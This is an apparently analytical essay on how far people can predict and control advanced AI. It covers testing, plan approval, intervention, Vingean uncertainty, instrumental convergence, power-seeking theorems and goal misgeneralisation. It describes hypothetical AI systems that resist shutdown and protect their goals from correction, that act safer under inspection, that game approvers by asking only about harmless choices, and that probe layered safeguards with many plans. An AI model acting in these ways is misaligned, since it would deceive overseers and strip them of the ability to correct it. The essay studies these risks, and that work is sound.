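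Even this modest result holds only if use resembles the tests. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a textbook on business statistics, gives the conditions as independent events with a constant probability. A system might never fail in the kinds of situation its testers tried, which make up 99% of its use, but fail one time in ten in the other 1%. A million uses would then include 10,000 unfamiliar situations and about 1,000 failures. More tests of the same kind would not have found any of these failures.

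Generality makes such a mismatch more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, points out that people will have reasons to use a general system in an ever wider range of settings, so testers will struggle to build an environment that represents them. It quotes engineers who wrote in 2012 that complete testing was already becoming impossible for unmanned military systems because they had too many possible inputs and decisions. MIRI adds a difficulty that ordinary software does not present. A system may act to look safer than it is if its model of the world includes its inspectors and passing their inspection would serve its goal. The test itself would then make the failure rate under test differ from the failure rate in use.

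Gradual release is a reasonable way to handle the purely statistical part of this problem. Suppose a company has had *n* uses without a failure and now allows another *n*. If the failure rate is at its upper bound of 3/*n*, the company should expect about three failures in the new batch, however large *n* is. It can therefore keep doubling the use of its system and stop to make repairs whenever something goes wrong. This works well when a failure means a lost parcel, but three failures are far too many when each could kill thousands of people.

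The calculation also assumes that failures happen separately, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another. If a thousand mistakes are spread over a year, the company has a chance to learn from each one before the next, but it may learn only once if they all happen on the same morning.

### Approval of plans

A person who approves a system's plans before it carries them out does not have to predict them, because the system shows them to her. She has to judge what the plans would do, which is often much easier than inventing them. Approval therefore works better than a list of prohibitions when the methods are new. It fails when the approver cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, and it fails most completely when people would not recognise a strategy as effective even after seeing it.

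*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies to AI an economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the practical ability to get one's choice carried out. A board that approves every budget without understanding it has only formal authority. Similarly, a person who relies on an AI system's own account of its plan when deciding whether to approve it may keep the right to refuse but have no basis for using it.

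Giving the principal more information would help, but in the model an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to find things out, so the principal may get better work by staying ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the model may matter for AI systems that take account of what people know, because such a system would have an incentive to influence how much its approver finds out. They also wonder whether a system's readiness to ask for human input could indicate how well its goals match the approver's, since a system with badly matched goals loses more by being overruled. They point out that a system could defeat this test by asking constantly about harmless choices and never about the others.

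Human review also takes time. If a group of agents takes 10,000 steps a day and a person needs one minute to review each, reviewing a day's steps takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) calls human oversight costly in many real applications, though it is still the gold standard in AI governance. Kolt gives the example of AutoGPT, an early agent that needed its user's consent for certain actions. Its developers intended to relax this requirement gradually until it covered only selected actions.

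Requiring human approval for large or irreversible steps is sensible, and most companies do this with their employees, but it depends on someone knowing which steps are large. For example, ten purchases that are each too small to need approval could together supply a laboratory that nobody would have approved.

### Intervention during operation

Intervention requires the least knowledge of the system's plan. A householder with a smoke alarm has no idea how the next fire will start, and the alarm works just as well for a faulty heater as for a dropped cigarette. What she needs is a sign that something is wrong and enough time to act on it. The time has to satisfy a simple condition:

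time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose a company takes ten minutes to notice a suspicious payment, twenty to decide what to do, and five to block the account. Thirty-five minutes is quick enough if the bank can reverse payments for a day, but far too slow if a system can delete the only copy of the company's records in two seconds. People can either respond faster or allow more time before the harm becomes irreversible, and the second is often easier. If the company keeps a backup on a separate machine, it can restore the deleted records next week.

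Chin and colleagues list several ways for the left-hand side to fail. Sensors may be too coarse, or may report a problem long after it began, like the sales figures that came too late for Wiener's bottle manufacturer. People may freeze when deciding, or act at the wrong moment. They may also face too many small disturbances at once. If a system takes 100,000 actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them will produce 1,000 false alarms a day, and the operators may soon stop reading them.

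A narrow alarm still requires some foresight, because operators who watch for one known form of attack will miss the others. Watching for bad results, such as money leaving an account, covers more methods but may give a later warning. Operators must also know what to switch off. Kolt notes that an agent can create further agents to help it, so people may have to find and stop those as well. He quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents with no record of who set them up or who may turn them off could end up like abandoned satellites in orbit.

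### Employees and markets

People already control a great deal that they can't predict. No employer knows how each member of staff will spend the afternoon, and nobody could write down the right action for every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the people who draft a contract cannot think of everything, that thinking of more would cost too much, and that a court could not verify some of the terms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible input and output.

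Employment works despite these gaps. Suppose a firm pays someone for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, so the law and social norms supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also relies on general duties. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), these duties exist because nobody can make every wish explicit. Some parties leave contracts incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more.

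Markets need even less foresight. A city gets its bread every morning without anyone predicting the bakers' recipes or prices. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, voluntary trade leads to a point where nobody could gain without someone else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that most work in economics studies how far real markets are from those conditions. Still, a bakery that sells bad bread loses customers, and its competitors can see why.

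These examples show that control doesn't always require predicting methods, but it does depend on much else. Kolt divides the traditional ways of governing human agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and doubts that they will transfer easily to AI agents. A threat to dock an employee's pay works because she wants the money, but it will affect a machine only if money matters to its goal. On the other hand, machines may lack the self-interest that causes most trouble with human agents, and Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence of it in AI systems. That is an advantage, but it doesn't fix a goal that leaves out something people care about, such as the vases.

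Human employees do not behave perfectly either when their pay depends on an incomplete measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite mechanics who earn a fee for each completed repair and tell customers they need unnecessary repairs. Customers can protect themselves by paying for a second opinion and going elsewhere next time.

### Where these safeguards weaken

People who disagree about AI risk often disagree about whether such second chances will exist. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun thinks people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages as a spam filter does. He observes that new technologies have always led to new defences.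 Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to remain free of errors for a century or more. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology. According to Koçak and colleagues, they differ over how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

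People can learn from small failures only if the first serious failure is a small one. If that failure may be irreversible, or may cause harm faster than people can respond, they have to rely more on judging the system in advance, which brings back the problems of testing and approval. A measure that halves the chance of extinction is worth having even if the remaining risk is still too high, so Yampolskiy goes too far in concluding that partial safety does not exist where human survival is at stake.

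A system that adapts to safeguards can weaken them by finding plans that get past several at once, or by trying many plans. Suppose a company has three layers of protection, and each misses one dangerous plan in ten. If the layers fail independently, only one plan in 1,000 will get past all three. If plans that get past one layer also tend to get past the others, the figure may be closer to one in ten. Even with independent layers, a system that can try 1,000 separate plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. People can reduce that chance by shutting the system down after the first attempt they catch, provided it can't test its plans unobserved.

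Step 1 of the argument is about a planner much more inventive than anyone who designs its safeguards. Society copes with burglars and tax lawyers, who also adapt to safeguards, but they are only about as inventive as the locksmiths and legislators who oppose them, and they have to work at a human pace.

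## Predicting outcomes from goals without predicting methods

People who cannot predict a system's plans may still be able to predict the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its plans, but they knew it would aim for winning positions because they had written the code that compared positions and preferred the winning ones. Samuel made an early form of this argument in his reply to Wiener. If it also holds for general systems, the makers of a machine far more inventive than themselves can still know, before they switch it on, what outcome it will bring about.

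Deep Blue's programmers had more reason to be sure that it would try to win than that it would succeed. It lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two in 1996, and won the second by only three and a half to two and a half. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) point out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that nobody could determine by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, although an inspection might reveal that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. Predicting the outcome requires knowing both the system's goal and how good it is at achieving it.

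### Yudkowsky's posts of 2008

Yudkowsky worked out the reply in three posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means for a weak chess player to believe that Kasparov is very good at chess. Suppose Kasparov is playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. She can only guess the best move in each position, so she makes the same guess whichever of them is about to play. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help her predict any single move, but it does lead her to expect that the final position will be a win for him. A draw or a loss would be evidence against her belief.

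The post also gives the everyday example of a visitor to a strange city who gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. She cannot predict each turn he will take, but she is confident enough that they will arrive to accept the lift. She would make the same prediction if he lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different. She needs to know that he wants her to catch her flight, can plan a route and knows the roads, but she does not need to know the roads herself.

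Most forecasts also provide a way to work out the steps that lead to the outcome. An astronomer who wants a precise forecast of the planets calculates their motion forward from where they are now. Some forecasts skip the intermediate steps, but they usually rely on a formula that would give those steps too. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, anyone can work out which side will show after 100 minutes, and can use the same rule to find the side after 37. The visitor can use what she knows about her friend to predict where the journey will end, but not any of the turns along the way.

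One reader objected that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves do not reveal who will win. Gravity also never takes a ball uphill to reach a lower point beyond, while a driver may well head away from the airport to get to the motorway.

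A third reader thought the situation was real but quite ordinary, since a thermostat produces it too. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict how warm the room will be but not when the heating will turn on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat responds to any departure from 20°C. This explains the airport example well too. But a thermostat is a much easier case than a driver, because it has one thing to measure and one switch, and its makers know exactly how it works.

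*Aiming at the Target* generalizes the idea by treating an agent's preferences as an ordering of possible outcomes, which may include ties. In the order A < B ~ C < D ~ E, for example, B and C are tied, A ranks below them, and D and E are tied above them. A forecaster who knows this order should put more probability on the higher-ranked outcomes the more capable she thinks the agent is. The rule still works when the agent is losing, because a capable agent facing a powerful enemy may get B where a less capable one would have gotten A. A reader objected that this describes power as much as intelligence, since a rich man also gets more of what he wants. The objection matters for defining intelligence, but a forecaster only needs to know that the agent can bring about the outcomes it prefers.

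A prediction about an outcome can stay correct when an unexpected event makes a prediction about methods wrong. In the discussion of the post, one reader suggested giving a driver a list of turns without telling him the destination. If one road were closed, the list would no longer get him there. A driver who knew the destination would go around the closure, so a prediction that he would arrive would still be right even if he took different turns from the ones predicted.

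### RandomBlue

The third post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, contains a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move in every position. A computer then plays by choosing moves at random according to those probabilities. A later version replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue and calls the randomised player RandomBlue.

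Someone who plays against a RandomBlue built from her own forecasts assigns the same probabilities to its moves on every turn as she would to Deep Blue's. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond hers, and it plays worse than she does because she always makes the best move she can see, while RandomBlue makes it only some of the time. If she gives a total probability of 5% on each turn to moves that would in fact lose the game, RandomBlue will make at least one of them in 87% of 40-move games.

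She can't assign zero probability to the moves Deep Blue would never make, because she can't tell which ones they are. Now and then the winning move is a queen sacrifice that looks terrible to her, so she has to leave some probability on moves like that.

The same surprising move therefore leads her to opposite conclusions in the two games. When Deep Blue makes a move that she thought had one chance in a hundred, she concludes that it has found something she missed, and she becomes less hopeful of winning. When RandomBlue makes that move, she concludes that the random draw produced a bad move, and she expects to win sooner. Yudkowsky wrote that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not like the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator". Yampolskiy opened his paper on unpredictability with this sentence, although Yudkowsky goes on to say in the same post that the outcomes can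 be predictable.

Her two beliefs look inconsistent. By the rules of probability, the chance of a whole game is the product of the chances of its moves,

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a move given the moves before it. The chance that a player wins is the sum of P(game) over all the games that the player wins. If her figure for every move is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, then the sums should be the same too.

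For example, someone who does not know the four-digit code to a safe might watch its owner dial it. At each step, she gives every digit a one-in-ten chance, as she would for a stranger dialing at random. She still expects the owner to open the safe, but gives the stranger only one chance in 10,000. These beliefs are consistent because the owner's choices, unlike the stranger's, depend on the code, which she does not know.

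Chess has no hidden code. The rules determine which moves win, so an observer with unlimited computing power could work out the right move in every position, and she could no longer hold both beliefs at once. A real observer cannot do this, because with 30 legal moves on each turn, one player has about 10⁵⁹ possible sequences of moves over 40 turns, even if the opponent's replies never vary. She instead forecasts the result from what she knows about how Deep Blue chooses its moves and how well it has done before.

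Well-calibrated forecasts of a chess player's moves don't necessarily help an observer predict who will win. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If there are 37 legal moves, someone who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each a one in 37 chance, since exactly one of them will happen. Her forecasts would be the same for a champion as for a beginner. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the position of a better-informed observer, who is unsure of the moves but confident of the result.

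### Ratings

Chess players put numbers on predictions of this kind. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose opponent has a rating *D* points higher can expect to score

E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point.

| Opponent's advantage in rating | Share of the points the weaker player can expect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
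| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect about one win, or two draws, in 317 games. Sanders estimated the same gap between a grandmaster and AlphaZero playing without its queen. The rating formula has no term for openings, positions or moves, so a player could change her whole style without changing the forecast, as long as her rating stayed the same.

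Chess ratings are calculated from earlier games, mostly between players of fairly similar strength, so the prediction for a gap of 1,000 points is partly an extrapolation. The problem is more serious for general systems, which have no comparable record. Chess players meet thousands of times under the same rules, but nobody has yet watched a system far more capable than people pursue a goal in the world.

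### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this way of predicting much earlier, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), also using a chess computer as his example. Someone could predict the computer's behaviour from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), from the design of its program (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational player who wants to win and asking what such a player would do in its position (the intentional stance). Against a good program, the intentional stance is usually the only one an opponent has time to use during a game.

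In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction after an enormous calculation and can't understand how the human did it without one. The Martian predicts each movement of the steering wheel better than the human does, but he misses that the husband would still have brought wine home, by another route, if the first shop had been closed.

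Dennett accepted that the intentional stance has limits. It assumes that the system chooses sensibly, so it fails when a fault makes the program crash, and a technician then has to go back to the design or the physics. It can also become circular. If a goal is defined as the outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, an observer cannot use the goal to predict the outcome without other evidence of what the goal is. She may have read the program or watched earlier games, but she still has to assume that the goal will be the same next time. That assumption is safe for a chess program starting another game, but much less safe for a trained system in a new situation.

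### Replies to Vinge

Vinge's claim that the future beyond superhuman intelligence is unknowable drew similar replies in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on it. In *Singularity and Predictability*, Bostrom wrote that some predictions seemed reasonably safe. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several agents were competing, he thought economists could predict some of their behaviour.

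Bostrom also suggested that much more detailed predictions might be possible. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world fit its values, and its creators could influence those values. A forecaster might therefore only need to find out what the creators wanted. Bostrom allowed that the machine could end up with unintended values, but he thought this would take a serious mistake.

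The first step in this argument is to predict the machine's values from its creators' wishes, and the second is to predict the state of the world from those values. Samuel had assumed that the first step works, but Wiener had doubted it. The second step is Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov on a larger scale.

Nielsen's reply relied on the laws of physics and did not depend on goals. For instance, no agent on Earth can learn of an event four light years away less than four years after it happens, whatever the agent's goals or intelligence. Such predictions are about as safe as predictions can be, but we can infer very little from them about how people would fare.

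By the time Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky, the machine's values had become the main difficulty. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that people will have to verify those values, but warn that assurances about them can easily be empty, like a promise that the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold from a man who has no idea how. A check on a system's goal is useful only if a system with an unsafe goal would fail it.

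### Approving a successor

A machine that has to approve a more capable successor must, like its own programmers, reason about an agent more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call doing this reliably Vingean reflection. They compare a military drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Engineers could use existing methods to prove that the drone will obey certain rules of engagement, but the general would have too many clever options for anyone to check.

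Much of the early work used simple models called tiling agents, in which an agent approves a successor of the same kind, which approves another, and so on, like identical tiles across a floor. Suppose that each agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. The first agent does not know which actions its successor will take. It does know that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove the following:

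for every action *b*, if T proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

Anyone who trusts T will think it obvious that an action is safe if T proves it safe, but the agent has to prove this general statement from T. The logician Martin Löb showed that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", T can already prove P. The agent could therefore prove the general statement only if T already proved that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle.

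An agent can justify trusting a successor that relies on weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial solutions in simplified models. Soares and Fallenstein concede that the obstacle may look specific to formal logic, which practical systems would not use for most of their reasoning. They reply that many of the same difficulties appear in early probabilistic versions of the problem.

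People manage without proofs of this kind. A retiring director can appoint a successor more able than she is, based on his record and character. Yudkowsky and colleagues want stronger assurance for a machine that rewrites itself, because it may have to make a million changes to its own code in a row without a single catastrophic one. The machine can learn from a failed tactic and try another, but if each code change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million changes would be 63%. They also think a strong guarantee is more realistic for the machine's motives than for its success, because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the outside world.

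### Instrumental convergence

Some predictions require little or no knowledge of the goal. If explorers found a well-made alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for. Similarly, agents with very different final goals may share many intermediate goals, a tendency known as instrumental convergence.

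In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. Omohundro thought that almost any goal would give a capable system similar reasons to act in these ways. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and argued that they will appear unless something counteracts them.

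He also expected such a system to protect its goal from change, since a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. This tendency would help preserve the right goal, but it would also make a wrong one harder to correct later.

Deep Blue had the goal of winning at chess and never resisted being switched off, because no sequence of chess moves protects a computer's power supply. Omohundro's argument, unlike Vinge's principle, is specifically about general systems, because it applies to systems that can plan about their own hardware and the people who operate it.

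Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. A small example shows the reasoning. Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to outcome A, or right, after which it can choose between B, C and D. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. Six put A first, and the other 18 put B, C or D first. For any goal that makes A best, swapping A's value with that of B, C or D gives three other goals that favour turning right. So three times as many goals favour turning right as turning left. If A stands for being switched off, most goals favour staying on.

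The theorems depend on several conditions:

- The agent chooses the best possible actions for its goal, in an environment with a finite number of states that it can fully observe.
- The environment has enough symmetry for the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, as B alone is a copy of A in the example.
- For the results about where the agent ends up in the long run, it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.
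- "Most goals" means most rearrangements of the values that a goal gives to outcomes, with every rearrangement counted equally.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the first requirement, that the agent choose perfectly. They showed that it is enough if changing a decision procedure's parameters can easily redirect it from one outcome to another. The last condition is harder to remove, because developers do not draw a system's goal at random from all the possible rearrangements. The proportion of goals that favour power is therefore not the probability that a trained system will seek it. Turner later wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, because it might mislead people into thinking that optimal behaviour is a practical guide to what training produces. An agent can also keep its options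 open without taking anything from anyone else.

The theorems therefore make it less surprising that very different goals could lead to similar behaviour, and they identify the structure that produces this similarity. They do not establish how any actual system will behave.

### What the reply needs

A forecaster needs to describe the goal correctly, which is harder than it sounds. *Aiming at the Target* gives the example of a woman who drives to the supermarket. She is trying to get food, and ultimately to avoid starving, so she wouldn't go if she knew the shelves were empty. Someone who thought her goal was to reach the building would predict her behaviour correctly until she learned the shelves were empty, and would then wrongly expect her to go anyway. One reader added that she might go every Saturday out of habit, even if there were a better way to get food.

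A correct forecast of a system's goal covers only the outcomes that the goal is about. The visitor can be sure of reaching the airport without knowing whether her friend will speed or knock over a cyclist on the way. This is easy to overlook in chess, because a player who sacrifices her queen and wins has lost nothing. Outside games, the means have their own consequences, and people who know that a system will achieve its goal know nothing about those consequences unless the goal takes them into account. This is a serious gap in the reply, because people are often worried about those consequences.

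A system's goal predicts the outcome only if the system is competent enough for the task and the opposition. A beginner wants to win at chess as much as Kasparov does. When two players have equal ratings, an observer who knows that both want to win still can't predict the winner with better than even odds. Predicting outcomes from goals therefore works least well for systems of middling ability, which may be inventive enough to surprise people but not reliable enough to count on. It works better as systems become more capable, which is also when their methods become hardest to foresee.

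Finally, the agent has to be able to steer the relevant part of the world. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses an argument that intelligence is of limited use past a certain point because errors build up until predictions fail. If an agent cannot tell which action will lead to its goal, an observer cannot predict the outcome from knowing that goal.

How much a small error matters depends on whether the agent can correct its course. Suppose an error of one millimetre doubles every minute. After 20 minutes it is more than a kilometre. But if the agent can measure the error every minute and bring it back down to a millimetre, it never exceeds two millimetres. An observer could then predict the agent's position hours ahead, even if she could not predict any of the corrections.

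Knowing an agent's goal helps predict an outcome only if the agent has sensors and controls fast and strong enough to bring that outcome about. Nobody has them for the weather. If a superintelligence with today's equipment wanted a particular field to be dry on a particular afternoon next year, knowing its goal would not help anyone forecast the rain. If it wanted a wedding party in that field to stay dry, people could safely predict that it would succeed, because it could put up a tent.

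### Forecasting a bad outcome

A weak player who expects to lose to Deep Blue is using its goal to predict an outcome she does not want. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues applied the same reasoning to both good and bad outcomes of AI. They hoped that people could guarantee a machine's motives, but they also predicted that a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction if they became powerful enough. These systems could do so without hating anyone, if their goals would be better served by different uses of the energy and other resources that keep people alive.

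Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the prediction much more strongly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, they think it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but easy to predict that it would. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals that its makers did not intend, that nearly all such goals would be better served by a world without people, and that people would lose the resulting conflict.

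This forecast does not require knowing the machine's goal, as long as it is not one of the few best served by keeping people alive and well. It therefore depends heavily on instrumental convergence. Turner's theorems give it less support than they might seem to, because they are based on counting possible goals, not on which goals training is likely to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the machine is far more competent than people, by a margin comparable to the 1,000-point gap between chess players. Chaos undermines their forecast less than one might expect. It may be impossible to steer towards a precise result a year from now, but human extinction is a broad target, and an agent far more capable than people could correct its course many times on the way.

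Anyone who rejects the book's conclusion because nobody can know what a superintelligence would do must also reject Bostrom's hopeful 1998 forecast. Both infer outcomes from goals in the same way, and they differ mainly over whether the machine's builders can choose its goal.

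## When a system's goals are themselves hard to predict

Anyone who wanted to know Deep Blue's goal could read the part of its program that compared chess positions. Today's AI systems have no such part. Their developers reward certain behaviour in training until the system reliably produces it, and then have to infer what goal it has learned to pursue. They can infer the wrong goal because several goals or beliefs fit the same behaviour, because the system has acquired a goal nobody had in mind, or because it does not pursue any one goal consistently.

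### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much an observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance can predict about a system in a new environment after watching it in another. They assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, a representation of what causes what, and that it takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer has seen those effects too, and she knows the system's goal, which is the utility it maximises, but she doesn't know its world model.

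In their main example, an AI system chooses treatment A or B, and its goal is for patients to do well. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the usual results and the results that two possible world models predict for these new patients.

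| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result with A / B | First model, pressure fixed at 1: A / B | Second model, pressure fixed at 1: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | 0 | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 3 | 0 | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 4 | 1 | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | 0 | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
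| Share who do well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit all the observations, but a system with the first will prescribe B to the new patients and a system with the second will prescribe A. At blood pressure level 1, the models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, who were at that level anyway, but different predictions for the other three types, whom nobody has ever seen at that level. Watching the system treat another million ordinary patients would not show which model it has, because both models make the same predictions for all of them.

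The outcome is uncertain as well as the method. If the first model is true but the system uses the second, it will prescribe A, and only 20% of the patients will do well, when 80% could have. An observer who was right about the system's goal and had always seen it succeed would have expected 80%.

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can prove that at least one decision is not the best under any world model that fits the evidence. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out every decision except one. Their first theorem states exactly when weak predictability is possible after a change that fixes some variables at values *z*, as the second drug does. Utility runs from 0 to 1. For each decision *d*, let *p*(*d*) be how often the observer has seen the values *z* together with the context *c* that she is interested in, such as the patient's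 age group. Let *q*(*d*) be how often she has seen values other than *z*, and *y*(*d*) the average utility when *c* and *z* occurred together. She can rule out a decision *b* if and only if there is another decision *a* for which

*y*(*a*)*p*(*a*) / [*p*(*a*) + *q*(*a*)] > [*y*(*b*)*p*(*b*) + *q*(*b*)] / [*p*(*b*) + *q*(*b*)]

The left side is the worst that *a* could do, assuming that every case she has not seen under the new conditions turns out as badly as possible. The right side is the best that *b* could do, assuming that every unseen case turns out as well as possible. If the worst case for *a* is better than the best case for *b*, the system will not choose *b*, whichever world model it has.

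When there is no context, *p* and *q* add up to 1 and the condition becomes *y*(*a*)*p*(*a*) > *y*(*b*)*p*(*b*) + *q*(*b*). In the medical example, A could help anywhere from 20% to 80% of the new patients, and B anywhere from 40% to 100%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

She can do so if the new conditions were common enough among the old patients. Suppose that 90% of them already had blood pressure at level 1, and that 80% of all patients were at that level and did well with B, compared with 40% for A. Even if the remaining 10% would all do badly with B and well with A, B would help 80% and A only 50%, so she can be certain that the system will not prescribe A. If A were dangerous, this would be a useful safety guarantee that doesn't require her to know how the system reasons.

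The formula also implies that, if the treatment does not affect blood pressure and there is no context, the observer can rule out a decision only when more than half of the old cases already met the new conditions. In the original example only 40% did, so no pattern of results would have let her rule one out. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range of possible world models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if people tell the system only that something about blood pressure has changed, and nobody knows what, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much evidence she has.

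They also relax their assumptions. The next table gives each treatment's smallest possible advantage over the other, measured as the difference in expected utility by the system's own estimate. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's figure is above zero.

| What the observer may assume about the system | Smallest advantage of B over A | Smallest advantage of A over B |
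|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs and a known goal | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Slightly inaccurate beliefs | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own measure of health, with no known relation to the real one | −1 | −1 |

If the system also overlooks small differences in utility, a figure has to exceed some threshold above zero. Knowing how the causes fit together helps the observer by tightening the bounds. The last row is the worst possible case because the figures cannot go below −1. An observer who has no idea how the system's goal relates to the intended one learns nothing from its past behaviour about what it will do under the new conditions.

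These results concern proof, which requires the observer to allow for every world model that fits the data, including very contrived ones. A doctor would find it odd, for example, if a change in blood pressure reversed the effects of both treatments in exactly the patients nobody had tested. An observer who needs only a probable forecast can give such models little weight. The bounds apply only to observers who rely on behaviour alone, and developers can also examine a system's internals and training.

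### Goal misgeneralisation

Developers can be wrong about a system's goal even though they chose what to reward. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant to train. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this.

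One well-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged the enemies on the way, so it had kept its skill at the game.

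During training, the agent's behaviour had been compatible with at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall, and moving to the right. The researchers separated the last two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the system also has a "critic", which estimates how promising each situation is and guides the agent's learning. The critic gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so two parts of one small system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

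Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal rather than just a means of opening chests. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

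Unlike a system that hacks its reward, the CoinRun agent scored badly on a measure that its designers had chosen correctly. They had followed Wiener's advice to put the right purpose into the machine, but the agent learned a different goal.

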